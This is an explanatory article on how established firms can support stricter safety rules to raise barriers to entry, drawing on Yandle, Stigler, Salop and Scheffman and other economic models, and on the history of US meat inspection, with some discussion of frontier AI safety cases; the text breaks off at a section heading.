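# Incumbent firms' support for stricter safety rules as a barrier to entry

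## How a safety rule can help the firms it binds

Firms usually resist safety rules that cost them money, but an established firm, or incumbent, will sometimes support such a rule or ask for a stricter one because it costs smaller and newer competitors more. The rule then acts as a barrier to entry, a cost or requirement that makes it harder for a new firm to enter a market than for an established one to stay there. Economists have written about this since at least the 1970s, mostly in industries such as trucking, airlines and drugs, and critics now accuse the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) of doing it.

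### Bootleggers and Baptists

The American economist Bruce Yandle noticed this pattern after joining the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, where he reviewed rules that agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency were proposing. He arrived with examples of wasteful rules, such as one requiring petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a plant-wide target would have achieved as much for far less money. He blamed ignorance and planned to teach the regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and sometimes feared that he and his colleagues would succeed in abolishing them.

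Yandle concluded that he had misjudged what both sides wanted. Regulators preferred simple, uniform rules, which left them fewer decisions to get wrong and were easier to enforce. Firms and unions wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses, and a carefully drafted rule could provide it while the public saw only a measure for the common good. He called the resulting alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they shut down legal competitors one day a week. Yandle did not think the practice was new, since London's weavers had got a clause into the Magna Carta that held all cloth in the realm to the London standard.

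Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) explains why a lasting rule needs both groups. A politician cannot tell voters that a law exists to enrich bootleggers, so the Baptists supply a reason that voters can accept. The bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Once the law is in force, the Baptists also monitor its enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

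Yandle also argued that Baptists care about the principle behind a rule, while bootleggers care about its details. A bootlegger will support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, which would hurt his own trade. Yandle therefore told readers to look for signs of the bootleggers' influence in how a rule is drafted: a required technology, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, or a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a rule that binds new ones.

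The theory may be too easy to apply, because almost any safety rule has someone who supports it on principle and someone who makes money from it. Yandle himself remarked that once you know the theory, you see such pairs everywhere. In one of his own cases, from the early 1990s, protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres under the same rules, earned 81% more in one quarter than a year earlier. The company had hired biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own, which suggests that it saw the opportunity. But the restrictions came from court decisions and agency actions, and Yandle offered no evidence that Weyerhaeuser brought those about.

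### Stigler's theory of acquired regulation

Yandle described his idea as a footnote to the work of University of Chicago economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler had argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply in return for votes and resources. An industry might seek four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over new rivals' entry, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing.

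Stigler thought most industries would rather control entry than receive cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Import quotas on oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but the existing refiners would have had to divide it with every new refiner. The public puts up with such arrangements because each voter loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile.

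Stigler accepted two limits to his theory that matter when the suspected beneficiary is a large firm. First, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Second, government imposes some rules on unwilling industries, though Stigler thought these were exceptional.

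Stigler's evidence for his thesis was thin. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. He took the last result as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggested instead that rail hauls may be longer in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. They added that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests when a rule can serve both, and that his theory fits poorly with the environmental and consumer rules that industry fought in the years around his article. An essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary rejected the thesis outright, arguing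 that it almost always matters greatly whether regulators believe a rule will have good consequences.

Peltzman later took a position between these views. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he holds that rules can reduce competition even when they improve health or safety on balance. Large drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

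### Motive, effect and capture

Arguments about incumbents and safety rules often conflate three claims. The first is that a firm wants a rule because it will hurt rivals, and the second is that the rule does hurt them. The third and most serious is regulatory capture, which means that the regulated industry has used its influence to shift regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

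Suppose a country has one large maker of pressure cookers and several small ones, and the regulator is considering an annual burst test that would cost each maker $200,000. For the large firm, which sells a million cookers a year, the test would add 20 cents to the cost of each cooker. For a small firm that sells 10,000 a year, it would add $20.

- *Motive alone.* The large firm lobbies for the test in the hope that its rivals will quit. The regulator had already decided on it from hospital burn records, and a laboratory then offers the same test for $2,000. Nobody quits.
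- *Effect alone.* The large firm opposes the test and loses. The burn records justify it, the regulator adopts it, and two small makers close.
- *Capture alone.* The large firm, wanting only to save its own $200,000, persuades the regulator to replace the test with a form that every maker signs. Rivals save the same amount. Cookers go on bursting.

Roughly speaking, the large firm profits from the test only if the test raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own costs. The difference in cost per cooker is not enough to determine whether that happens.

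Real disputes seldom come with such complete information, and commentators tend to fill the gaps with whichever claim is easiest to support. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. To establish capture, a critic must give a falsifiable account of the public interest, demonstrate that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted intentionally and strongly enough to have plausibly caused much of that shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. For example, scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter as proof that the railroads captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss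 reply that the letter proves only what one interested lawyer expected.

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test for capture and admit that it may miss some real cases, since firms do not usually document their attempts to twist a rule. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or replaced. Capture can make rules looser as well as stricter. They call it "corrosive capture" when firms get regulation weakened to save themselves money, as the pressure-cooker maker did with its form.

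### Safety cases and goal-based duties

How much a safety rule favors incumbents depends partly on what it requires. One proposal would make AI developers produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry; carmakers, hospitals and high-rise builders have since adopted them.

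Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They sketch one for a frontier AI system, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose systems. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who have attacked the system to find weaknesses. The scope covers who will have access to the system and under what safeguards. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not suggest that it would be enough to approve a real system.

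A duty to produce a safety case is usually goal-based, which means the law sets the result, and the firm chooses how to achieve it and must show that it has. Under a prescriptive rule, the law also sets the steps. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) compares a requirement to stop people from falling off a cliff with a requirement to put up a one-meter rail. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, gives the example of motorway speeds, where the law could require drivers to go no faster than is prudent or to stay under 70 miles per hour.

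British regulators moved toward rules that set safety goals after official reports in 1972 and 1990 criticized rules that prescribed specific steps. Under the prescriptive rules, a company that had carried out every required step had met its legal duty even if people then died. The steps were also based on past accidents, so they suited new technology badly and, as Penny and colleagues observe, could prevent firms from using the best current methods.

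On Yandle's account, goal-based duties should appeal less to bootleggers, because a prescriptive rule gives a captive market to the firm that owns the technology it names, while a goal lets a newcomer reach the same result more cheaply. But goals have their own compliance costs, which small firms may struggle to bear. Decker found concerns in some sectors that smaller firms did too much or too little to comply, often with a compliance consulting industry developing around them. Buhl and colleagues expect that showing compliance with a safety-case duty will often cost developers more than following a rule, with less legal certainty. The duty can also work differently for large firms. In British air traffic control at the time of the 2001 paper, large organizations approved their own safety cases under procedures that the regulator had accepted and then audited, while smaller ones typically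 submitted theirs to the regulator for approval.

Regulatory capture is a risk whether firms must follow detailed rules or make a safety case. Buhl and colleagues note that lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of detailed rules. But judging a safety case takes discretion, which leaves room for favors, and a regulator that relies on companies to explain their safety practices may never develop its own expertise.

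### Tightening and freezing

A safety-case duty can start out very weak. Buhl and colleagues describe a version in which developers submit their safety cases but the regulator cannot penalize them or stop a release. Officials would practice reviewing the cases, and government would add enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future systems pose serious risk. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, likewise advise governments to begin with broad principles under close oversight, build up the regulator's capacity quickly, and probably move toward more specific rules over time. Under either plan, government decides later whether to add enforcement powers or more specific rules, and the regulated firms will have views on that decision.

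Tightening a requirement means making it stricter after its adoption. A government can lower the accepted level of risk, demand stronger evidence or more independent review, or cover more systems. With a goal-based duty, it can do some of this without changing the goal. For example, the draft British standard for air traffic software that Penny and colleagues describe had one objective, to make risks tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, but five levels of evidence. At the higher levels, the regulator expected a second, independent argument for the same claim.

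A legislature can freeze a requirement at its current level by denying the regulator power to update it. In a federal system, it can also use preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. States can still go further if the federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

An incumbent may have reason to want a safety rule either tightened or frozen. If a stricter rule would cost rivals more than it costs the incumbent, tightening increases its advantage. If the incumbent has already paid to comply and newcomers have not, freezing the rule leaves them with that expense and spares the incumbent any more. The economist W. Kip Viscusi thought he saw the second pattern in American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. He wrote that the large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, presumably because the capital cost of compliance kept newcomers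 out. Carpenter and Moss, who quote him, object that a rule can also stay the same because of inertia, public support or the difficulty of passing laws in Washington. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist's later account of government service, suggests that support for existing rules is common, since companies favor less regulation in general but often form coalitions to resist particular cuts.

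A demanding duty can still keep entrants out once it is frozen, but freezing a duty that any serious entrant can meet mainly protects the incumbent from stricter rules later. That would be closer to corrosive capture, and Carpenter and Moss cite preemption as one of its tools. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised.

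A firm can also come to regret rules that protect its technology. Yandle pointed out that the technology can become obsolete while the rules still bind the firm. Regulation protected AT&T's telephone monopoly, but it also barred the company from the more profitable businesses that microwave, computer and satellite technology opened up.

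## Economic models of when firms gain from stricter rules

The large pressure-cooker maker would profit from a burst test only if the test raised the price of cookers by more than it raised the firm's own costs. Economists worked out this condition in the early 1980s. Later models cover rules that cost every firm the same amount and standards that depend on what firms invent.

Most of these models include a rule's costs but leave out the injuries it prevents. They can show when a firm would profit from a stricter rule, but not whether the rule is a good one.

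### Raising rivals' costs

Competition lawyers had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals close and then raises its price. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a firm could often do better by increasing its rivals' costs. Rivals with higher costs quickly cut output, which pushes up the price, so the large firm can profit without first losing money or forcing any rival to close. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

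"Raising Rivals' Costs" (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The small firms take the market price as given and produce until the cost of one more unit, their marginal cost, equals that price. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand. If a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, they produce less at any given price, and the dominant firm can sell its present output for more. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

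Salop and Scheffman write the condition with elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price in percentage terms. When supply and demand are straight lines, it comes to this:

c × S ÷ (S + D) > k

The rule adds c to the small firms' marginal cost and k to the dominant firm's average cost. When the price rises by a dollar, the small firms make S more units and buyers purchase D fewer.

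Suppose a large firm sells 80 units at $80 each and the small firms sell another 40. The large firm's average cost is $40, so its profit is $3,200. For each dollar the price rises, buyers take one unit fewer and the small firms together make one more, so S and D are both 1. A safety rule adds $20 to the cost of each unit the small firms make. If the large firm keeps selling 80 units, the price rises by half the added cost, to $90, and the small firms cut back to 30 units.

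Whether the large firm gains from the rule depends on its own compliance cost. If the rule adds $6 to its average cost, the firm makes $44 per unit and $3,520 in total. If the rule adds $12, the firm makes $38 per unit and $3,040 in total, less than it earned before, even though the rule costs its rivals much more per unit. Adjusting its output would recover only $2 of the loss.

According to *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), a large firm can most easily gain from a stricter rule when the rule sharply cuts its smaller rivals' supply but adds little to its own average cost, and when buyers have few alternatives. If buyers can switch to a perfect substitute, the price cannot rise and the large firm gains nothing. The paper also shows that the rivals do not always lose. A rule may add more to the cost of their last few units than to their average cost, and the price can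 then rise by enough to leave them better off. The paper suggests that "collusive" might describe the conduct better than "predatory" in such a case.

### Bidding for and against a rule

A firm that would gain from a rule still has to get it adopted, and its rivals may pay to stop it. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats this contest as a kind of auction. The bids are lobbying, lawsuits, economic reports and campaign contributions, or believable threats to spend on them. If each side will bid as much as it stands to gain or lose, and the higher bid wins, a rule passes only when its supporters gain more than its opponents lose, so that the industry's total profit rises. Consumers' losses don't affect the outcome, because the model assumes that consumers are too scattered to bid.

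How much an incumbent must spend to win affects which rule it asks for. In one of the paper's examples, the incumbent can choose between a rule that gains it 100 and costs its rivals 80, and a milder one that gains it 90 and costs them 50. If it can win merely by threatening to outspend them, it will choose the harsher rule. If it must actually spend as much as they would have spent to stop the rule, it will choose the milder one, which leaves it 40 rather than 20. Well-organized opponents can therefore lead an incumbent to seek a milder rule even when they fail to block it.

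Newcomers are usually easier to shut out than established rivals. An established firm will fight hard against a rule that stops it from selling, because closing won't recover the money it spent on its factory, while a firm that has yet to build can invest elsewhere. But an extra unit from either lowers the market price by the same amount, which is why Salop and colleagues call keeping out entrants a "better buy". They assume that entrants bid at least a little against a rule, but a company that hasn't been founded yet cannot bid at all.

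A large incumbent might even want a rule that permanently raises its own production costs. Small rivals will resist a rule less if they expect high prices afterward, since those would make up for some of what they lose. But once the rule is in force, the large firm may be tempted to cut its price and take their customers. If the rule makes every firm install smokestack scrubbers that raise the cost of producing each unit, the large firm has less reason to cut its price. It accepts the lost efficiency because rivals who expect prices to stay high will resist the rule less, so it can spend less to overcome their opposition.

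This model leaves out much of politics by assuming that regulators are passive and that each group of producers acts as one, with no member leaving the lobbying to the others. Salop and colleagues acknowledged that there was little solid evidence of such rent-seeking behind environmental and safety laws. They hoped the model could at least rule out rent-seeking as the explanation for a rule that could not plausibly have raised both rivals' costs and the incumbent's profits.

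They also warned against using market share to judge whether a firm gains from a rule. A firm's output can fall under a new rule while its profit rises, because marginal costs determine how much it produces and average costs determine what it earns.

### When every firm pays the same

An annual audit costs roughly the same whether a firm sells a lot or a little. This fixed cost does not change the cost of making one more unit, so it does not affect the price as long as every firm stays in the market. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can profit from a higher fixed cost even if it pays as much as its rivals, because one of them may leave the market.

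This example uses a standard model in which identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce. The price falls by $1 with every unit they produce, and the first unit would sell for $60 more than it costs to make. With n firms, each makes 60/(n + 1) units and earns $60/(n + 1) on each unit, so its profit is $3600/(n + 1)² minus its fixed cost. Suppose that each firm's fixed cost is $110 and that a new rule would add $35 to it.

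| Firms in the market | Profit of each before fixed costs | Profit with a fixed cost of 110 | Profit with a rule that adds 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 290 | 255 |
| 3 | 225 | 115 | 80 |
| 4 | 144 | 34 | −1 |
| 5 | 100 | −10 | −45 |

Without a rule, four firms earn 34 each, and a fifth would lose money. If a rule costs each firm 10, profits fall to 24 each and all four stay. If it costs each firm 35, all four make small losses until one leaves, and the other three then earn 80 each. Buyers pay more because the firms' margin on each unit rises from $12 to $15.

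The three surviving firms would lose from a slightly stricter rule. Raising its cost from 35 to 80 drives nobody else out and cuts their profits to 35, about what they earned before there was any rule. If the cost rises above 115, a second firm leaves and the remaining two earn up to 175 each. A firm that was certain to survive and could set the rule at any level would raise the cost above 290, because then only one firm can cover its costs, and it earns up to 500. Few regulators would give a firm that choice. If there is a limit on how strict the rule can be, a firm sure of its own survival wants the rule to remove as many rivals as the limit allows, at the lowest cost that will remove them.

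So firms in this market want a rule just strict enough to exclude a competitor, and they want it to stay unchanged, but only while entry remains expensive. Suppose cheaper equipment later reduces the base fixed cost from 110 to 90. With the cost of the rule still at 35, the three remaining firms earn 100 each, but a fourth firm could enter profitably, which would leave all four earning 19. The incumbents can keep it out by getting the cost of the rule raised above 54, and they would still earn nearly 81 each. A company might therefore oppose any change to a rule for years and then ask for a stricter one, in both cases to keep competitors out.

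Before the rule, the four firms could not have been earning more than 44 each, or a fifth would have joined them. A rule just strict enough to exclude one firm leaves the others with 81 each. Hviid and Olczak prove that the basic result does not depend on these numbers. The remaining firms gain from such a rule when going from four firms to three raises each one's profit by more than going from five to four does, and likewise for smaller numbers of firms. This condition holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms. The firm that brings about the rule can gain even when its own fixed costs rise by more than its rivals' do, but an equal increase in the cost of every unit usually leaves it worse off.

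### Which firm leaves

This calculation does not determine which of the four identical firms will close. If all four faced the same risk, the rule costing 35 would still look attractive on average, because a three-in-four chance of earning 80 is worth 60, compared with a certain 34. But that average may not reassure a manager whose own company might close.

Hviid and Olczak argue that when one firm brings about a costly rule, its rivals should infer that it intends to stay, because a firm that planned to leave would not have bothered to raise everyone's fixed costs. The rivals should then conclude that one of them had better leave. This settles which firm leaves when there are only two, but with four, the three rivals still have to work out which of them it will be.

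The argument requires rivals to know who caused the rule and what it will cost. It is much weaker when a trade association lobbies for all its members, or when the regulator had its own reasons to act. In practice, the firm with the least money to cover a few years of losses is probably the most likely to leave, and it may not be the least efficient. Hviid and Olczak show that a firm with higher production costs can push out a more efficient rival if the difference between them is not too large.

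For a rule to drive out an existing competitor, the cost must also be one that a firm can avoid by leaving the market, such as that of a yearly audit. A firm that has already built a testing laboratory cannot recover the money by closing, although the cost of building one can still deter a newcomer. Firms that cannot recover their costs may prefer to stay and compete less fiercely. Hviid and Olczak cite a laboratory experiment in which sellers with large fixed costs used price signals to try to reduce competition.

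### Gains without excluding anyone

A firm may also profit from a stricter rule that drives nobody out. *Rent Increasing Costs* (Langenfeld and Morris, 1990) examines groups such as professional associations, whose members cannot legally agree on a price but can agree on rules that make their work more expensive. In its example, 76 identical firms each sell 50 units at a price of 62 and just break even. They adopt a rule that makes each firm's costs rise faster as its output grows. The firms all cut output, the price rises to 75, and for a time they all make a profit, although the rule puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

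The profit attracts new firms, and the group tightens the rule further as they arrive. Eventually 104 firms each sell 24 units, still at a price of 75, and again only break even. Yet none of them wants to repeal the rule, because every firm would then expand, the price would fall below its original level, and many firms would have to close. An industry may therefore defend a costly rule long after the rule has stopped being profitable, so its support is poor evidence of how much it earns from the rule.

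Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found another way for regulated firms to gain. In their model, one firm develops a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. Both spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. A suitable minimum standard for both firms commits each to investing in safety, which can raise both firms' profits and make the product safer.

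A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe than it would have been with no rule, because the developer knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall and so spends less on safety. In many of these cases the developer gains at the expense of the specialist, its business partner, so a search for injured competitors would miss the gain. The model has only one developer, so it cannot show how either rule would affect entry into AI development.

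Safety pressure may even help newcomers if it falls mainly on the largest firms. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models an established AI company that risks its reputation if its system behaves badly, and a new company that can get away with more violations and compete on performance instead. Closer scrutiny of the dominant companies then makes entry easier, but it also leads to a race to the bottom on safety. *Safety vs. Performance* also cautions that other kinds of safety requirement might affect entry differently. A rule that exempts small developers could also make entry easier, at least until they grew large enough to fall under it.

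### Influencing what the regulator thinks is possible

A regulator often has to set a standard before anyone knows how much it will cost firms to meet it. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modeled what firms do when the regulator can revise the standard later. In his model, the regulator announces a target for cutting pollution, and the firms decide how much to spend on cleaner technology. The regulator sees the results and adjusts the target, and then the firms compete for customers.

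The more a firm in this situation shows to be achievable through innovation, the stricter the standard becomes, which uses up some of the savings. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But a stricter standard also raises competitors' costs, and may raise them by more than the firm's own if competitors have fallen behind in the technology. The firm will hold back on innovation if it expects to lose more from the ratchet effect than it gains from competitors' higher costs.

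In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist has no competitors to hurt and does not innovate. The regulator settles for a 77% cut in pollution per unit and achieves 83% of the possible improvement in public welfare. If the regulator could promise not to change the standard, the monopolist would innovate and the figure would rise to 98%. With two competing firms, it reaches 99% even without a promise, because each firm must innovate or risk the other doing so and raising its costs.

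That competitive pressure depends on each firm keeping its invention to itself. When 80% of each firm's progress spills over to its rival, both stop innovating, and the standard falls from a 97% cut to a 90% cut.

Puller also varied how far one firm trails the other. When the gap is modest, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep both in business, and the leading firm gains little from further innovation. When the gap is wide, the leader innovates heavily to get a strict standard that drives its rival out, and the regulator accepts this because the gain in clean air outweighs the loss of competition. When the gap is wider still, the regulator gives up on regulating. An incumbent that wanted a strict rule would therefore prefer its rivals to be well behind, but not so far behind that the regulator gives up. These results come from one set of equations and chosen values, and Puller did not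 claim that they hold in general.

Real cases seem to fit both sides. Analysts have accused American carmakers of stalling on emission controls in the 1970s, which delayed the standards by several years. Whirlpool, on the other hand, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. A vice president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw government regulation as a competitive advantage. His complaint is weak evidence of Whirlpool's motive, since Maytag stood to lose from the rules, but Whirlpool did invest before it lobbied, as the theory predicts.

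The oil company Unocal gained from a California gasoline standard because its rivals had to pay it in order to comply. Unocal applied for a patent on cleaner gasoline in December 1990, and six months later it showed the state's air regulator research suggesting that such gasoline would be fairly cheap to make. It did not mention the patent application. In November 1991 the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with key parts of the application. Unocal then amended the application to resemble the standard more closely, received the patent in 1994 and announced in January 1995 that it would collect royalties. Courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The standard may still have been good for California's air.

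### Grandfathering, sunk costs and certainty

A rule that exempts existing plants is unusually favorable to their owners. In the formula above, k is zero for them, so any increase in price is profit. Such exemptions are common. Huber (2011) gives the example of emissions trading in which new power plants have to buy credits at auction while existing plants receive them free, based on their past emissions.

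Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explained why firms would want standards for themselves and stricter ones for newcomers. A pollution limit that makes every firm cut its output can push the price above average cost, so they all earn more. That extra profit lasts only if new firms can't enter and compete it away, and a tougher standard for new plants keeps many of them out. Firms that plan to expand benefit less, because their new plants would also have to meet the tougher standard.

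Groups other than incumbent firms also have reasons to support grandfathering, which exempts existing plants from stricter rules. Fitting controls to a new plant is usually cheaper than adding them to an old one, and many people think it unfair to change the rules after someone has invested. Environmental groups often support strict limits on new plants because these limits look like progress, and legislators can avoid imposing costs on the factories where their voters work. Grandfathering can therefore become law without much pressure from the firms it favors, so its presence in a statute suggests that incumbents had influence but doesn't prove it.

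Exempting existing plants from stricter rules can be worth a great deal to their owners. *What's Old Is New* (Hsu 2006) gives the example of a coal-fired power plant that would cost $600 million to build without modern pollution controls and $750 million with them. The owner of an exempt plant has an advantage worth at least $150 million over anyone who builds a new one, but keeps it only while the old plant runs, so the exemption rewards owners for patching up old equipment. Stavins adds that where old plants are dirtier than new ones, a stricter standard for new plants can increase total pollution for a time. That time may be very long for equipment that lasts as long as a power plant.

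Firms also respond to an exemption before it takes effect. According to *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, companies that expect a regulator to hand out rights according to past use will race to use more, and may pollute more than they would have with no regulation planned. *Grandfathering* (2019), a research review, found that the practice removes the incentive to cut pollution ahead of a rule. A company that expects an exemption therefore has reason to support a future rule and to delay preparing for it.

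Even without an exemption, an incumbent that has already paid to comply with a rule may want it left unchanged. Viscusi thought this was true of the large textile mills. Hsu argues that a firm with expensive controls for one pollutant will try to protect that investment and will see rules on other pollutants as a threat.

Whether a firm supports a rule depends partly on whether its compliance costs are one-time or recurring. A firm that must prepare a new safety report every year would save money if the rule were repealed, as would its rivals. It will defend the rule only if protection from new competitors is worth more than the reports cost.

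Finally, a firm may want a frozen rule so that it can plan. A power plant takes decades to pay for itself, and its owners want to know which rules will apply over that time. Hsu expected firms to resist changes to a 2000s reform of the American rules for new plants by claiming that they had relied on it in their long-term planning. This argument suits incumbents, but it may also be true. In Puller's monopoly example, a regulator who can promise not to revise the standard gets more innovation and cleaner air. But the standard in that example is demanding, and freezing a weak standard would only keep it weak. Hsu also doubts that investors need as much protection from new rules as they ask for, since people who can forecast a plant's finances for decades can be expected to think about its pollution too.

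### What the models predict

Several of these conditions can apply to one company at once. For example, it may have a cheap way of complying that rivals cannot copy, but also expensive equipment that a stricter rule would make useless. The models do not show which effect will be larger, and a preference that fits a selfish motive may equally come from sincere concern for safety. They are more useful when an incumbent asks for a rule that would lower its profits under every condition below, because a wish to exclude rivals is then a poor explanation.

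| Condition | Predicted preference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter rule would raise the price at the firm's present output by more than its average cost | Tighten | The firm earns more even if it sells no more |
| Buyers can easily switch to an unregulated substitute | Weaken | The firm pays to comply but cannot raise its price |
| A small increase in fixed costs would drive out a rival, and the firm is confident of staying | Tighten, just far enough | The survivors' gain exceeds the added cost |
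| The weakest rival has left, and the next is far from leaving | Freeze | More strictness adds cost without removing anyone |
| Entry becomes cheaper | Tighten again | The existing rule no longer keeps newcomers out |
| The firm might itself be the one to leave | Weaken | It could pay for the rule with its own business |
| The firm has a cheap way to comply that rivals cannot copy | Tighten | Its rivals' costs would rise by more than its own |
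| The firm has no rivals, or they can copy its progress | Weaken, and hide what is achievable | Showing progress brings a stricter standard and little advantage |
| The rule exempts existing plants, and the firm does not plan to expand | Tighten for newcomers, freeze the exemption | Its competitors pay and it does not |
| The firm has paid a one-time cost that newcomers still face | Freeze | Repeal would help entrants, and a new standard could waste the investment |
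| The firm is planning a long-lived investment under a rule it can meet | Freeze | It can predict its costs |

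## Case histories from meat, coal, cigarettes and toys

Models can be used to work out when a stricter rule would be profitable for an incumbent, but finding out whether firms have sought rules for that reason requires historical evidence. Critics of regulation often cite four American laws, on meat inspection, coal-fired power plants, cigarettes and toys. In each case a large company or industry supported a rule that burdened its rivals more than itself, though the details support the theory less clearly than short accounts suggest.

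### The Chicago packers and meat inspection

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big meatpackers, known as the Beef Trust, had lobbied for the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 and for an earlier inspection law in 1891, and that they liked regulation best when it fell on their many small competitors. He was disputing the familiar account, in which Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the filth of Chicago's slaughterhouses and Congress forced inspection on the companies that ran them.

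Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, agrees that the packers profited but finds that they never campaigned for a government-enforced cartel. In May 1906 the Senate passed a bill that would have made packers pay for their own inspection. The packers helped friendly congressmen draft a replacement that charged taxpayers instead. Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris & Co., told a House committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also wanted smaller firms brought under the law. The large packers had accepted federal inspection since 1891 and lost money whenever an inspector condemned a carcass, a loss their uninspected rivals avoided. The Senate reluctantly accepted the House version in late June.

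Small packers did badly under the new law. According to Newman, the number selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. The Department of Agriculture could refuse to send an inspector to a plant it thought too small to justify the expense, and that plant then had to stop selling across state lines. Others had to rebuild or buy separate machinery to meet sanitary standards that the modern Chicago plants already nearly met. Over the same four years, Armour & Co.'s profits rose from 6% of its net worth to more than 9%. But the fall in the number of interstate packers overstates how many firms the law destroyed, because a packer who went back to selling within one state would drop out of the count without closing. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, also gives little weight to any health benefit, arguing that cooking made most diseased meat safe. Yet his report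 that the big packers secretly sold condemned meat to Americans in the 1890s is a fair reason to want inspectors.

The packers also wanted inspection to win back customers, a motive unrelated to small rivals. Meat sales had fallen after *The Jungle* came out, and a government stamp could reassure buyers. Packers had the same motive a generation earlier, when Germany and other European countries banned American pork over fears of disease and American meat exports dropped from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. They had at first worried that asking for inspection would look like admitting a problem, but they supported it once they saw that they could present it as a guarantee of their meat.

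Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the 1891 law partly to the packers' opponents. Local slaughterhouses were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and farmers feared the power of the companies that bought their livestock. Libecap's account concerns the earlier law, so it doesn't refute Kolko on 1906, but it changes who counts as the incumbent. In the 1880s the local butchers were the established firms, and the Chicago packers were newcomers with better technology. Newman reports that in 1889 butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require live inspection of out-of-state meat, which would have shut out beef slaughtered in Chicago. This attempt by small businesses to block entry was plainer than anything the packers did in 1906.

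The large packers' advantage did not last. Their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, then fell to 58% by 1929. Refrigerated trucks had let slaughterhouses move closer to the ranches, and grocery stores had begun buying directly from small packers. Federal inspection continued, and in 1967 Congress required states to hold plants that sold only within their borders to standards at least as strict as the federal ones.

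### High-sulfur coal and the scrubber rule

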